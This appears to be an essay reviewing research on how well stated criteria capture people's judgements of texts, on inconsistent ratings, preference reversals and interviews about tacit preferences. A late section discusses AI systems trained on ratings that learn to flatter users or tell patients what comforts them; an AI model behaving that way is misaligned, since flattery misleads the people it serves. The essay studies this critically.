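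A model trained on whole texts can also predict verdicts from cues other than the quality of the text. In an early version of the software task, a model that read proposed program changes predicted which ones maintainers would accept with an AUC of 0.749. But predicting from the project alone gave 0.794 on the same test, because some projects accept almost everything. The test also contained exact copies of texts from the training data. When the researchers tested a retrained model on projects it had not seen, its AUC was 0.584, and they retracted the earlier result.

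To find such cues, Spangher and colleagues scramble the words of a text to see whether the model can still predict the verdict, and they look for influences from outside the text, such as the time of posting. They also check whether a feature predicts the verdict only because it accompanies something else. Horror prompts, for instance, might attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. A language model then judges whether each remaining feature reflects the quality of the work or only the circumstances. The checks found all the false cues that the researchers planted as a test, including a mark added to 55% of successful jokes and 15% of the others.

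Once researchers have found a cue, they delete it from the texts, compare only texts that are alike in that respect, or subtract what the cue explains from each predictor's score. These corrections can also remove real preferences. If readers simply like long stories, a correction for length hides that taste. The researchers accept that the corrected figures measure only what people prefer among texts of similar length, topic or genre.

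### The share for stories

To compare tasks, Spangher and colleagues calculate what one can call the articulated share:

articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 from each predictor's score gives its improvement over guessing. For story upvotes, the criteria score 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria achieve 0.165/0.292, or 57%, of the full model's improvement. The paper reports the same percentage for crowd-rated stories.

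The full model's score of 0.792 still depends partly on some spurious cues. Removing 70 of them lowers the score by about 0.05, and the trend points to a limit of 0.73.

| Full model's AUC for story upvotes | AUC with criteria | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.792, before the correction | 0.665 | 57% |
| 0.74, after removing 70 spurious cues | 0.665 | 69% |
| 0.73, the estimated limit | 0.665 | 72% |

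The two lower rows probably overstate the criteria's share, because they correct only the full model for spurious cues. Criteria can pick up such cues too, so a fair comparison would correct both. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the criteria miss 34–43% for this task, which means an articulated share of 57–66%. The corrected figures would match the top of that range if correcting the criteria lowered their AUC by about 0.01. The criteria therefore seem to capture well over half of what the full model learned about these stories, and perhaps as much as 70%.

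The correction also makes other doubts more important. The researchers estimate that an ideal language model applying the same criteria would raise their AUC by at most 0.031 on any task. A gain that large on stories would close about a quarter of the uncorrected gap of 0.127, but nearly half of the gap of 0.065 that remains at the estimated limit. A stronger full model would instead widen the gap. If one reached an AUC of 0.85 without using spurious cues, the same criteria would account for only 47%.

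The researchers tried several kinds of model for combining the criteria, but the AUC barely changed. They also isolated the part of the full model's score that the criteria could not reproduce and added it to the criteria, which raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773. So most of the full model's advantage comes from something the criteria don't measure, although some of that advantage may come from spurious cues, because this comparison used the full model's uncorrected AUC of 0.792.

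### Jokes, papers and crowds

In software, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85% of what the full model learned, though gaps on individual tasks were as large as 26% in mathematics and 28% in software. The largest gaps were in fiction and academic peer review, where the criteria missed 34–39%. The table gives some of the individual results from Spangher and colleagues.

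| Verdict | Who decided | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of lists of stories | Experts | No gap |
| Upvotes for jokes | Crowd | About 85% |
| Prizes for research papers | Experts | 64% |
| Acceptance of research papers | Gatekeepers | 61% |
| Citations of research papers | Crowd | 58% |
| Upvotes for stories | Crowd | 57% |

The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs judged jokes poorly, but written criteria did well. One of the strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, and many jokes do work that way.

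Another criterion, "virality/shareability", explains much less. Asking a language model whether a joke is likely to spread is close to asking it to predict the upvotes. A model that predicts them well must have learned from its training data what people find funny, and the criterion only prompts it to use that knowledge. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that people might find virality hard to predict. The 85% result therefore shows that a language model can judge jokes well from short instructions, but not that those instructions would help a person with a different sense of humour.

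Across 28 tasks, written criteria tended to capture more of experts' picks than of crowds' votes. The gap between what the criteria captured and what the full model learned also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). The researchers see this as consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to the life of a group. But an average of many votes is also less noisy than one editor's decision, so a model may learn finer patterns from it. One result counts against this second explanation, since tasks with more predictable verdicts did not have larger gaps relative to what the full model learned.

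The lack of a gap for best-of lists is weak evidence that experts can explain their choices. One such list, the Wigleaf Top 50 for very short fiction, provided only 1,568 stories, all already on an expert's longlist. A full model that learned little from so few similar stories would show no gap, even if the editors' taste were highly tacit. The ratio is also unstable when both predictors barely beat chance. If the full model's AUC were 0.55 and the criteria's 0.54, the ratio would be 80%, and an error of 0.01 in the criteria's AUC would move it to 60% or 100%.

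To find out what the criteria were missing, two people read 50 texts from each task that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or surprise at the end, and novelty. They could name these qualities but often could not describe them further, like the reader who gets stuck after naming "flow". The researchers tried to turn such observations into new criteria, but neither these nor descriptions drawn from the full model narrowed the gap in AUC by more than 0.025.

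### Picking the best of a group

A difference in AUC doesn't show how often two predictors would make different choices. Spangher and colleagues therefore looked at groups of competing texts, such as the answers to one question. For each group, they took the text the criteria predictor ranked highest and the text the full model ranked highest, and checked which of these people had chosen.

| Task | Full model's advantage in correct picks | Correct picks when the two disagreed, full model to criteria |
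|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers | 17.1 points | 4.4 to 1 |
| Acceptance of papers | 10.9 points | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted answers in mathematics | 6.7 points | 1.4 to 1 |
| Spotlight papers at conferences | 6.5 points | 1.3 to 1 |
| Upvotes for stories | 6.1 points | 1.5 to 1 |

The 4.4 to 1 ratio for citations counts only groups in which the two predictors picked different papers and one of them was right, so it doesn't mean that the full model was right 4.4 times as often overall. The full model did better in 13 of the 16 tasks that allowed this test. A small gap in AUC doesn't guarantee a small loss, because choices within a group can be close. In mathematics, the AUC gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but the loss from relying on criteria was 6.8 points for accepted answers and 1.4 for votes.

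The researchers also had the two predictors rank stories written by language models, mixed with some by people. The criteria predictor gave higher ranks to stories with dialogue, escalation and payoff, while the full model gave higher ranks to those with rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The full model's top story placed at about the 70th percentile in the criteria predictor's ranking, while the criteria predictor's top story placed at about the 60th in the full model's. Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting texts by written criteria loses unstated preferences. But no people judged these stories, and the full model had received the criterion scores during training, so it would tend to pick texts that also met the criteria.

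The difference between the two sets of favourites is easy to describe. The criteria included voice, so part of the problem may be how much weight each quality gets in a particular story. An interviewer might be able to ask a reader, for instance, whether a strong voice makes up for a plot in which little happens.

### From a crowd's verdicts to one person's taste

An articulability gap in upvotes could exist even if every voter could explain her own vote. Suppose hundreds of voters each like a different narrow kind of story, such as shipwreck stories, stories told in letters, or stories about talking animals. Each voter could state her rule in one sentence, but predicting the vote total might take hundreds of criteria. The full model could learn some of these from the texts, while a search that stopped at 144 criteria would miss many.

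Spangher and colleagues tested a version of this idea by building separate criteria predictors for different subfields in eight tasks. For story upvotes, the gap hardly changed (0.126 instead of 0.124). But this grouped the stories, not the voters. To separate shared taste from individual differences, the researchers would need to know who made each judgement, and they have that information only for peer review.

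Opposite tastes also cancel out in the totals, as they do when experimenters pool people's choices between faces. The readers in LiteraryTaste agreed so little that a crowd's verdict may leave out most of what an interviewer wants to know about one reader. Totals can't show whether a person makes the same choice when asked again, so nobody can use them to apply the first part of the test for a tacit preference.

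The written criteria raise the same problem as the photograph captions. They came from search methods that had access to the verdicts, so they are more like the linguist's account of a reader's picks than the reader's own description of her taste. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show what the voters themselves could have explained.

Some of the verdicts also measure things other than preference. Citations reflect how much attention a paper attracts, and a maintainer may reject good code because the project has other priorities. A gap between the verdicts and the written criteria may therefore have nothing to do with taste, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim that it measures tacit knowledge.

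Their work provides strong evidence that written criteria may not fully replace a large set of verdicts, even after a long search for better criteria. Someone could apply the same methods to a single reader's choices, as long as she made enough of them.

### Do reasons help a model judge fiction?

Two other studies of creative writing seem to disagree about whether it helps to put judgements into words. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) found that models did best when they learned directly from verdicts and gave no reasons. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that models did far better when they wrote out their reasoning than standard reward models, which only output a score.

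Fein and colleagues also used upvotes from r/WritingPrompts. In each pair of stories, the one with more upvotes had at least a moderate lead and had been posted later, so it could not have won just by being visible for longer. The longer story won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length favoured neither story. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

The best standard reward model, trained on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, picked the winner 78% of the time. A model trained to name the winner without explaining its choice did about as well. When the researchers also trained such models to explain their choice first, accuracy fell to 72%. The best judge without special training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

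The drop from 78% to 72% resembles what happened to the women who explained their taste in posters, but it may have a simpler cause. The models learned from explanations written by another language model, GPT-4.1, not from the voters' own reasons. Learning from poor explanations could make a model worse even if better ones would have helped.

Fein and colleagues also identified 32 patterns in the stories, some of which they could name, such as a protagonist's inner thoughts or witty dialogue. A simple predictor using only these patterns was right 61.2% of the time. With accuracy in place of AUC in the formula for the articulated share, these patterns account for 40% of what the best trained model learned (11.2/28), and Claude's verdicts account for 82% (23/28). CreativePreferences gave 57% to about 70% for votes on the same forum. But Claude read the whole stories and could respond to qualities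 it never mentioned, so the 82% doesn't really measure how much words can convey.

Ying and colleagues built their test, WritingPreferenceBench, from English and Chinese texts by 20 language models. They removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or obvious failures to follow the instructions. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3 using a written rubric. The rubric described a 3 as creative and fit to publish, and a 2 as competent but predictable. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators favoured the same text.

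| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the texts | Reddit users | Language models |
| Who judged them | Reddit voters, without instructions | Annotators trained on a rubric |
| Had the reward models learned from this kind of verdict? | Yes | No |
| Standard reward models | 78% (best) | 52.7% (average) |
| Models trained to give reasons first | 72% | 64.6% (average), 81.8% (best, in English) |
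| Judges without special training | 73% (best) | 53.9% (average), 68.7% (best, in English) |

Ying and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 52.7% and 81.8%, which compares an average with the best single result. The three models that reason in words averaged 64.6% over both languages, about 12 points more than the standard reward models. Two of the three are the same size, but one scored 56.8% in English and the other 81.8%, so reasoning can't fully explain the scores. Among general-purpose language models, those designed to reason did no better than the rest. The choices of OpenAI's o3 matched the annotators' on only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below half to be chance, so they apparently differed from the annotators' in a consistent way.

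Some of the published figures need checking. Two different reward models have identical English scores in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The preferred English texts also vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, so they can't have been matched very closely for length. Ying and colleagues emphasize how much a model's accuracy varies between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8% in one comparison. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores are multiples of one eleventh. That suggests there were only 11 pairs, in which case a model that guessed would get three or fewer right about one time in nine.

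Training probably explains much of the difference between the standard reward models in the two studies. LitBench's models were trained on tens of thousands of verdicts from the forum that supplied the test, while those in WritingPreferenceBench were trained on other people's judgements of other texts. On five other sets of judgements, mostly about edited or machine-written prose, LitBench's best model scored only 47% to 67%, much like the standard reward models on WritingPreferenceBench. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories for LitBench's own prompts, people preferred the model's top choice to its bottom choice only 56% of the time. Fein and colleagues add in the preprint that Claude did no better than chance on these stories.

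The rubric may also explain why reasoning in words looked more useful in WritingPreferenceBench. Its annotators had learned to look for originality, style and emotional effect, so criteria stated in words shaped their verdicts. A model that considers such qualities one by one may match those verdicts better than it matches the votes of Reddit users, who had no rubric. But the two studies also differ in their writers, judges, languages and models, so the rubric's effect remains uncertain. In a direct test, some people would judge a set of stories with a rubric and others would judge the same stories without one. Researchers could then train models with and without written reasoning on each set of verdicts, and see whether reasoning helps only where the judges had a rubric.

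## Repeat tests and interviews that show what comparisons miss

Most of the studies so far used people's choices as the standard for judging what they said about their preferences. But a choice is also an answer to a researcher's question, and it may not reflect a preference. A person may pick one of two texts without preferring either, or because of how the researcher displayed them, or for a reason she would reject if someone pointed it out.

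### The same reply, scored 10, 50 and 100

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. Many of them apparently had no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues, who rank answers from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, looked for the same problem in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

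Neither dataset included planned repeats, so the researchers searched for accidental ones. They used a program to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with inconsistent scores | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
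| Inconsistent share for the median person | 56% | 37% |
| Average gap between the two scores, all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% must have differed by about 59 points or more on average for the overall average to reach 23.7. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined most closely differed by 35 points on average. The share of pairs that differed by 15 points or more may therefore be higher than 20%, or the overall average may be lower than 23.7.

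In those 44 cases, the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. One person typed "Hello" on three occasions and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes because they saw nothing in the content that could support a preference.

They classified another 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, because people could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like measurement errors, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. The last case seemed to be a genuine but unsettled opinion about politics.

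The 57% is a share of cases selected for their inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so the identical prompts that got identical replies were probably mostly greetings and other stock phrases, which are the least likely to inspire a preference.

Whether a case counted as a non-attitude or a constructed preference depended only on what the reply was about, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistency about generic content counted as a non-attitude. Some of the swings may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants scored opening replies next to replies from other models, so a person with the same taste throughout might give a plain greeting 100 beside three worse replies and 50 beside a warmer one.

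To test whether wording affected people's scores in PluriHarms, the researchers found three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing and compared the two scores each person gave. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

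Ghafouri and colleagues take such swings as a sign of constructed preferences. But nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so some of the 17% might have changed their scores even if the wording had stayed the same.

People with below-average consistency also rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the others, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't just random noise that averages out. However, someone who rates almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could produce part of this pattern. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent people would improve a reward model.

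They also reject inattention as a full explanation, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. A few planned repeats and a "no preference" button would be easy safeguards. In opinion surveys, offering an "I don't know" option greatly changes the results.

### One at a time or side by side

Even a person with a real preference may show a different one when the examples appear together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had an average grade of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average grade of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one. They all said what salary they would pay, and Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and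 Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the averages:

| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Students knew what a grade of 4.9 meant at their own university, but most had no idea whether 10 programs was a lot. Next to a candidate with 70, 10 was clearly few. Students therefore gave experience more weight when they saw the candidates together. To check this, Hsee asked the students who saw only one candidate how well they could judge each attribute. On a scale from 1 to 4, their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience.

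A study of second-hand music dictionaries followed the same pattern. Students who saw two dictionaries side by side would pay more for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for the one with 10,000 entries and no damage. Among students who saw only one dictionary, those shown the undamaged one would pay more on average, though that difference could be due to chance. In the programmer study, the side-by-side difference could be due to chance. In both studies, though, the change between conditions was unlikely to be due to chance.

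Some reversals make people seem mistaken. An experiment by Hsee (1998) used two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set valued it more than other people valued the larger set when they saw only that one. People who saw both preferred the larger set, because comparing them helped people notice that it had more intact pieces.

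But a comparison can also draw attention to differences that would otherwise hardly matter. In a study that Hsee and colleagues review, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Someone who has to live with the unequal settlement may keep thinking about the neighbour's extra $200 and care less about the $100 she gained by accepting it.

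Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that such findings don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable. The answer may depend on what the editor plans to do with a reader's choices. When the reader compares two versions of a paragraph, she can see that one is 20 words longer. In a finished book she would see only one version and might not notice its length, though a jarring word would still bother her. Comparisons could therefore give length too much weight if the editor wants to predict what she will enjoy reading. They would be a better guide if she were choosing which of two drafts to publish.

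### Weights that shift between rating and choosing

Hsee's separate judgements came from different people, so they don't show that any one person's weights changed. In *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, Lee and Hare (2021) analysed six datasets in which the same people rated snacks one at a time and then chose between pairs. Models that let the weight of each attribute differ between the two tasks predicted people's choices, response times and confidence better than models that kept the weights the same.

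If a person gives pleasure more weight when choosing than when rating, her ratings will mispredict some of her choices even if she does both carefully. The claim that weights shift in this way comes from a preprint. The published version, *Evidence accumulates for individual attributes during value-based decisions* (2023), instead emphasizes that models of these decisions need to include individual attributes, so the shift in weights is less certain.

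Choosing can also change how people judge the attributes of their options. In *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021), 57 people rated 100 snacks for pleasure, nutrition and overall appeal, chose between them in 50 pairs, and then rated them all again. After the choices, people's ratings of the two snacks in a pair had moved further apart in favour of the one they had picked, for both pleasure and nutrition. The shift was larger when the choice had been difficult.

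Noise can produce part of such a shift. Suppose someone likes two snacks equally but happens to rate one too low and the other too high. If she then picks the one she underrated, her next ratings will probably move back towards her real opinion, and choosing will seem to have changed her mind. Researchers can measure this by having another group rate everything twice before choosing. Lee and Holyoak cite several studies in which the shift was larger when people made their choices between the two ratings rather than after both, so choosing seems to have an effect of its own.

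This complicates the advice to collect choices before asking for reasons, because the interview then records what people think after they have chosen. Someone who picked a snack for its taste might sincerely tell an interviewer that it is also healthy. In other experiments, Lee and Holyoak found similar shifts when people did different tasks with the snacks, such as judging how alike they were, so replacing the choices with another exercise wouldn't easily avoid the problem.

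### How much of the mismatch is noise

Economists have debated similar mismatches in decisions about gambles since the 1970s. People often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Some researchers concluded that people have no stable risk preferences and instead form new ones for each task. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) ask in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* how many of the mismatches could arise from stable preferences combined with imprecise answers.

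Suppose that 100 people each value an even chance of winning £30 at £12, so they all slightly prefer a sure £14. When they choose between the two, 90 take the sure £14 and 10 take the gamble by mistake. Naming the sure amount that is as good as the gamble is harder for them, and their answers scatter widely around £12. Only 60 name an amount below £14. We would infer from the choices that 90% prefer the safe option, but from the valuations that only 60% do, although their preferences are the same in both tasks.

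Under O'Donoghue and colleagues' basic assumptions, a person with a stable preference for the safe option will favour it more than half the time in both tasks, but not necessarily equally often. The researchers worked out which combinations of group results stable preferences could produce, and compared these with 747 experiments. In 70–80% of the experiments, people favoured the safe option more often when choosing than in the other task. Yet 80–90% were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

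That test is lenient, since even its strictest version allows half of all possible combinations. For 424 of the experiments, the researchers also had choices and valuations from the same people. They divided these data into 84 groupings and made stronger assumptions about how preferences and errors are distributed. This time they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groupings. People seemed more cautious when choosing than when valuing in about half of the groupings, and less cautious in the rest.

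A difference between two tasks doesn't by itself show that people's preferences have changed, but in many of these experiments noise doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. A rejection could also mean that the assumptions about errors were wrong, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge. Their data also cover only gambles. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower an answer can't easily explain the salaries in Hsee's study, because it would leave the averages unchanged.

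### When the longer text is always the more detailed one

Steady choices can still have more than one explanation. Suppose an editor has a large collection of answers to practical questions, in which each extra unit of length comes with an extra unit of detail. A reader chooses the longer of two answers 73% of the time when it is one unit longer. The editor wants to know whether the reader likes length or detail.

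Let a be the weight she gives to length and b the weight she gives to detail. If one answer is longer by ΔL and more detailed by ΔD, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that she chooses it as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aΔL + bΔD)))

In this collection ΔD always equals ΔL, so the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b)ΔL))

Her choices show that the weights add up to 1 (a + b = 1), but not how that sum divides between length and detail. More choices would only make the sum more precise. The table lists three readers who would make the same choices throughout the collection, and what each would do if someone padded an answer by one unit without adding detail.

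| Reader | Weight of length (a) | Weight of detail (b) | Picks the longer answer in the collection | Picks the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes length | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Likes detail | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Likes detail, dislikes length | −1 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

A program must still assign weights. If it penalises extreme weights, as many programs do, it will divide the sum equally and predict that the reader picks the padded answer 62% of the time. That prediction comes from the penalty, because the data contain no evidence about padding.

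The editor could ask the reader, "If two answers contained the same details, would you want the longer or the shorter one?" If she says "the shorter one, obviously", he has learned something he would not have learned from 10,000 more choices from the collection. He could also write a few padded answers and see what she picks, in case her reply was mistaken. But he has to suspect that she values length and detail differently before he can write them, and asking her is a quick way to find out.

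Real examples are rarely this extreme, but a strong correlation still increases the number of judgements needed. In an ordinary regression, separating two features that correlate at 0.95 takes about ten times as many judgements as it would if they were uncorrelated, and a correlation of 0.99 takes about fifty times as many.

Paired comparisons also don't show whether a reader likes either answer. Only the difference between the two scores affects the choice, so a reader who loves both answers and one who can't stand either may choose the same way. A 73% preference could also reflect a strong liking and careless choices, or a mild liking and careful ones.

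### Separating preferences from errors

Padded answers could separate length from detail, but no set of examples can show by itself whether a choice was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They divide the explanation of her behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents how she turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and errors. If π is her behaviour, an explanation fits whenever

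p(R) = π

For any R at all, there is some p that makes this true. The proof takes one line: let p be a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. The reader who always picks the longer answer could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | She picks what she wants | The longer answer |
| Shorter answers | She always picks the opposite of what she wants | The longer answer |
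| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer answer out of habit | The longer answer |

The middle description sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule it out by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the way of choosing adds only a few symbols, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake, is also among the simplest.

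A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated than the simplest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to cover how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that realistic accounts are never among the simplest is a conjecture, though, and the whole argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language.

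To get further, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make them constantly. If a man runs onto a platform as his train pulls out, onlookers assume he wanted to catch it. Researchers make them too when they fit a Bradley–Terry model, by assuming that people usually pick what they prefer and that their errors are random.

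Interviews don't fully solve the problem, because what a person says is also behaviour. "I shouldn't have picked that one" could be a sincere correction, an attempt to please the interviewer or a passing mood. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values vary with trivial details such as the order of the questions. An interviewer still has to assume that people are often right about their own mistakes. But this is easier to defend than assuming that they never make systematic mistakes, and it gives the interviewer a reason to ask.

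### Who should get the kidney

Two studies of moral judgements show what repeating questions and interviewing people can add to a series of choices. In both, people decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On average, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time. They did so more often when a case took them longer or seemed harder to them.

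Coin tosses would have produced far less consistent answers, so most of these answers reflected real attitudes. The design is also stronger than a search for accidental repeats because the researchers chose the cases in advance and counted the answers that stayed the same as well as those that changed. However, holding ten sessions in two weeks may have helped people remember their earlier answers.

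A repeat test can show that someone wavers over a case, but not why. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about their reasons for such decisions. The participants gave the patients' attributes different weights, as a pairwise model would predict. But they also described using shortcuts to simplify the decisions, changed their minds, and sometimes said they weren't confident, for instance because they had too little information about the patients.

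A simple pairwise model, which adds up weighted attributes, can misrepresent someone who decides by a shortcut. Suppose someone choosing which of two patients gets a kidney picks the parent if only one has children, and otherwise picks whoever would gain more years of life. If a parent of one would gain 5 years and a childless patient would gain 20, she would choose the parent. To reproduce that decision, a model that adds up years and children must give each child more weight than 15 years of life.

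The model then goes wrong when both patients are parents. Her rule favours a parent of one who would gain 12 years over a parent of three who would gain 8. The model counts the second patient's two extra children as worth more than 30 years in total, so it ranks him far higher. No other weights would get both cases right. A more flexible model might learn the rule from enough choices, but she could state it in one sentence.

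Comparisons can also miss exceptions. A person might normally hold heavy drinking against a patient, but not if he had stopped years ago. If the descriptions never mention whether a patient has stopped, her choices can't reveal the exception. They also don't show doubt, because the record of a choice looks the same whether she was certain or would have preferred not to decide. If she wavered because she needed a fact that the descriptions left out, the model may treat her wavering as random error.

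Twenty interviews can't show how common such rules are or how well the rules people described would predict their new choices. Some participants may have given reasons that merely sounded fair. People also expect to have to justify a decision about a kidney, so they may have more to say about it than about a paragraph or a painting. Researchers can still use the interviews to identify features and exceptions a model may need, then test those additions on held-out choices.

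### Is a liking for long or flattering answers a taste?

In PRISM, an answer's length counted for more in people's ratings than any other feature the researchers measured. A developer who trains a system on such ratings has to decide whether to give people the longer answers they seem to like. The developer faces the same question if people give higher ratings to answers that praise them.

On one view, these are tastes like any other. Someone who enjoys a long answer isn't making a mistake just because a researcher would prefer a short one. Longer answers often contain more, so correcting for length can remove a real preference, as it could with the Reddit stories. On this view, calling a taste a bias lets developers replace what people want with what they think people should want.

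On the other view, people may use length as a rough sign of something else, as PRISM participants perhaps did when they found longer replies more factual. Someone who picks a long answer because she wrongly assumes it is well researched prefers well-researched answers but is mistaken about this one. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly want to keep models from learning people's reactions to surface wording or the order of the options. They warn that a health assistant trained on ratings might learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

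Flattery makes the difference clearer. A woman who asks a system whether her business plan is any good may be delighted to read that it is excellent. If her delight depends on believing that the opinion is honest, it will probably vanish when she learns that the system praises every plan. She wanted a good plan, or at least an honest opinion, and rated the praise highly because she thought it was honest. Someone whose plan has just been rejected might give the same answer the same rating because they want encouragement, and still be glad of it knowing that it is only encouragement.

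An interviewer can tell a tacit preference from an error by describing the pattern and asking whether the person wants it to continue: "You usually pick the answer that praises your work. Would you still want it if you knew the system praised everyone's work?" If she says no, it makes sense to treat her liking for praise as an error and look for other signs of what she wants. If she says yes, the developer needs a better reason than his own disapproval to overrule her.

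Her reply does not always settle what she prefers. People may say "I prefer honest criticism" because it sounds respectable, just as they may credit a painting's colours or a party's guests. Someone might disown her liking for long answers and then be annoyed by every short one. The interviewer can test this by giving her shorter or more critical answers for a few weeks, telling her what has changed, and asking whether she wants to keep them. If she knows what the old answers were like and asks for them back, that is good evidence of a taste.

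How much weight to give her reply also depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to predict which answer she will click on tomorrow should count her liking for praise, whether or not she approves of it. If he is deciding how a system should advise her about her savings, he should give more weight to what she says she wants once she understands the pattern. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, and he can't learn from them which use she would accept.

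Asking about every choice would be tedious and mostly unnecessary. The choices that do need a question tend to leave some trace in the data, and each calls for a fairly specific one.

| What the investigator sees | What the choices leave open | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Two features nearly always occur together | Which one the person responds to | "If these were equally detailed, which length would you want?" |
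| The person changes her answer to a repeated pair | Whether she has no preference, sees two ways to judge, or lacks information | "Is there anything you'd need to know to be sure?" |
| Her ratings and her choices favour different examples | Which task is closer to the use she has in mind | "Will you be comparing these, or reading just one?" |
| A model fails on a recognisable group of cases | Whether she is following a rule or making an exception | "What made this one different?" |
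| She rewards a feature that may mislead her | Whether she would want a system to act on it | "Now that you know about this pattern, should it count?" |
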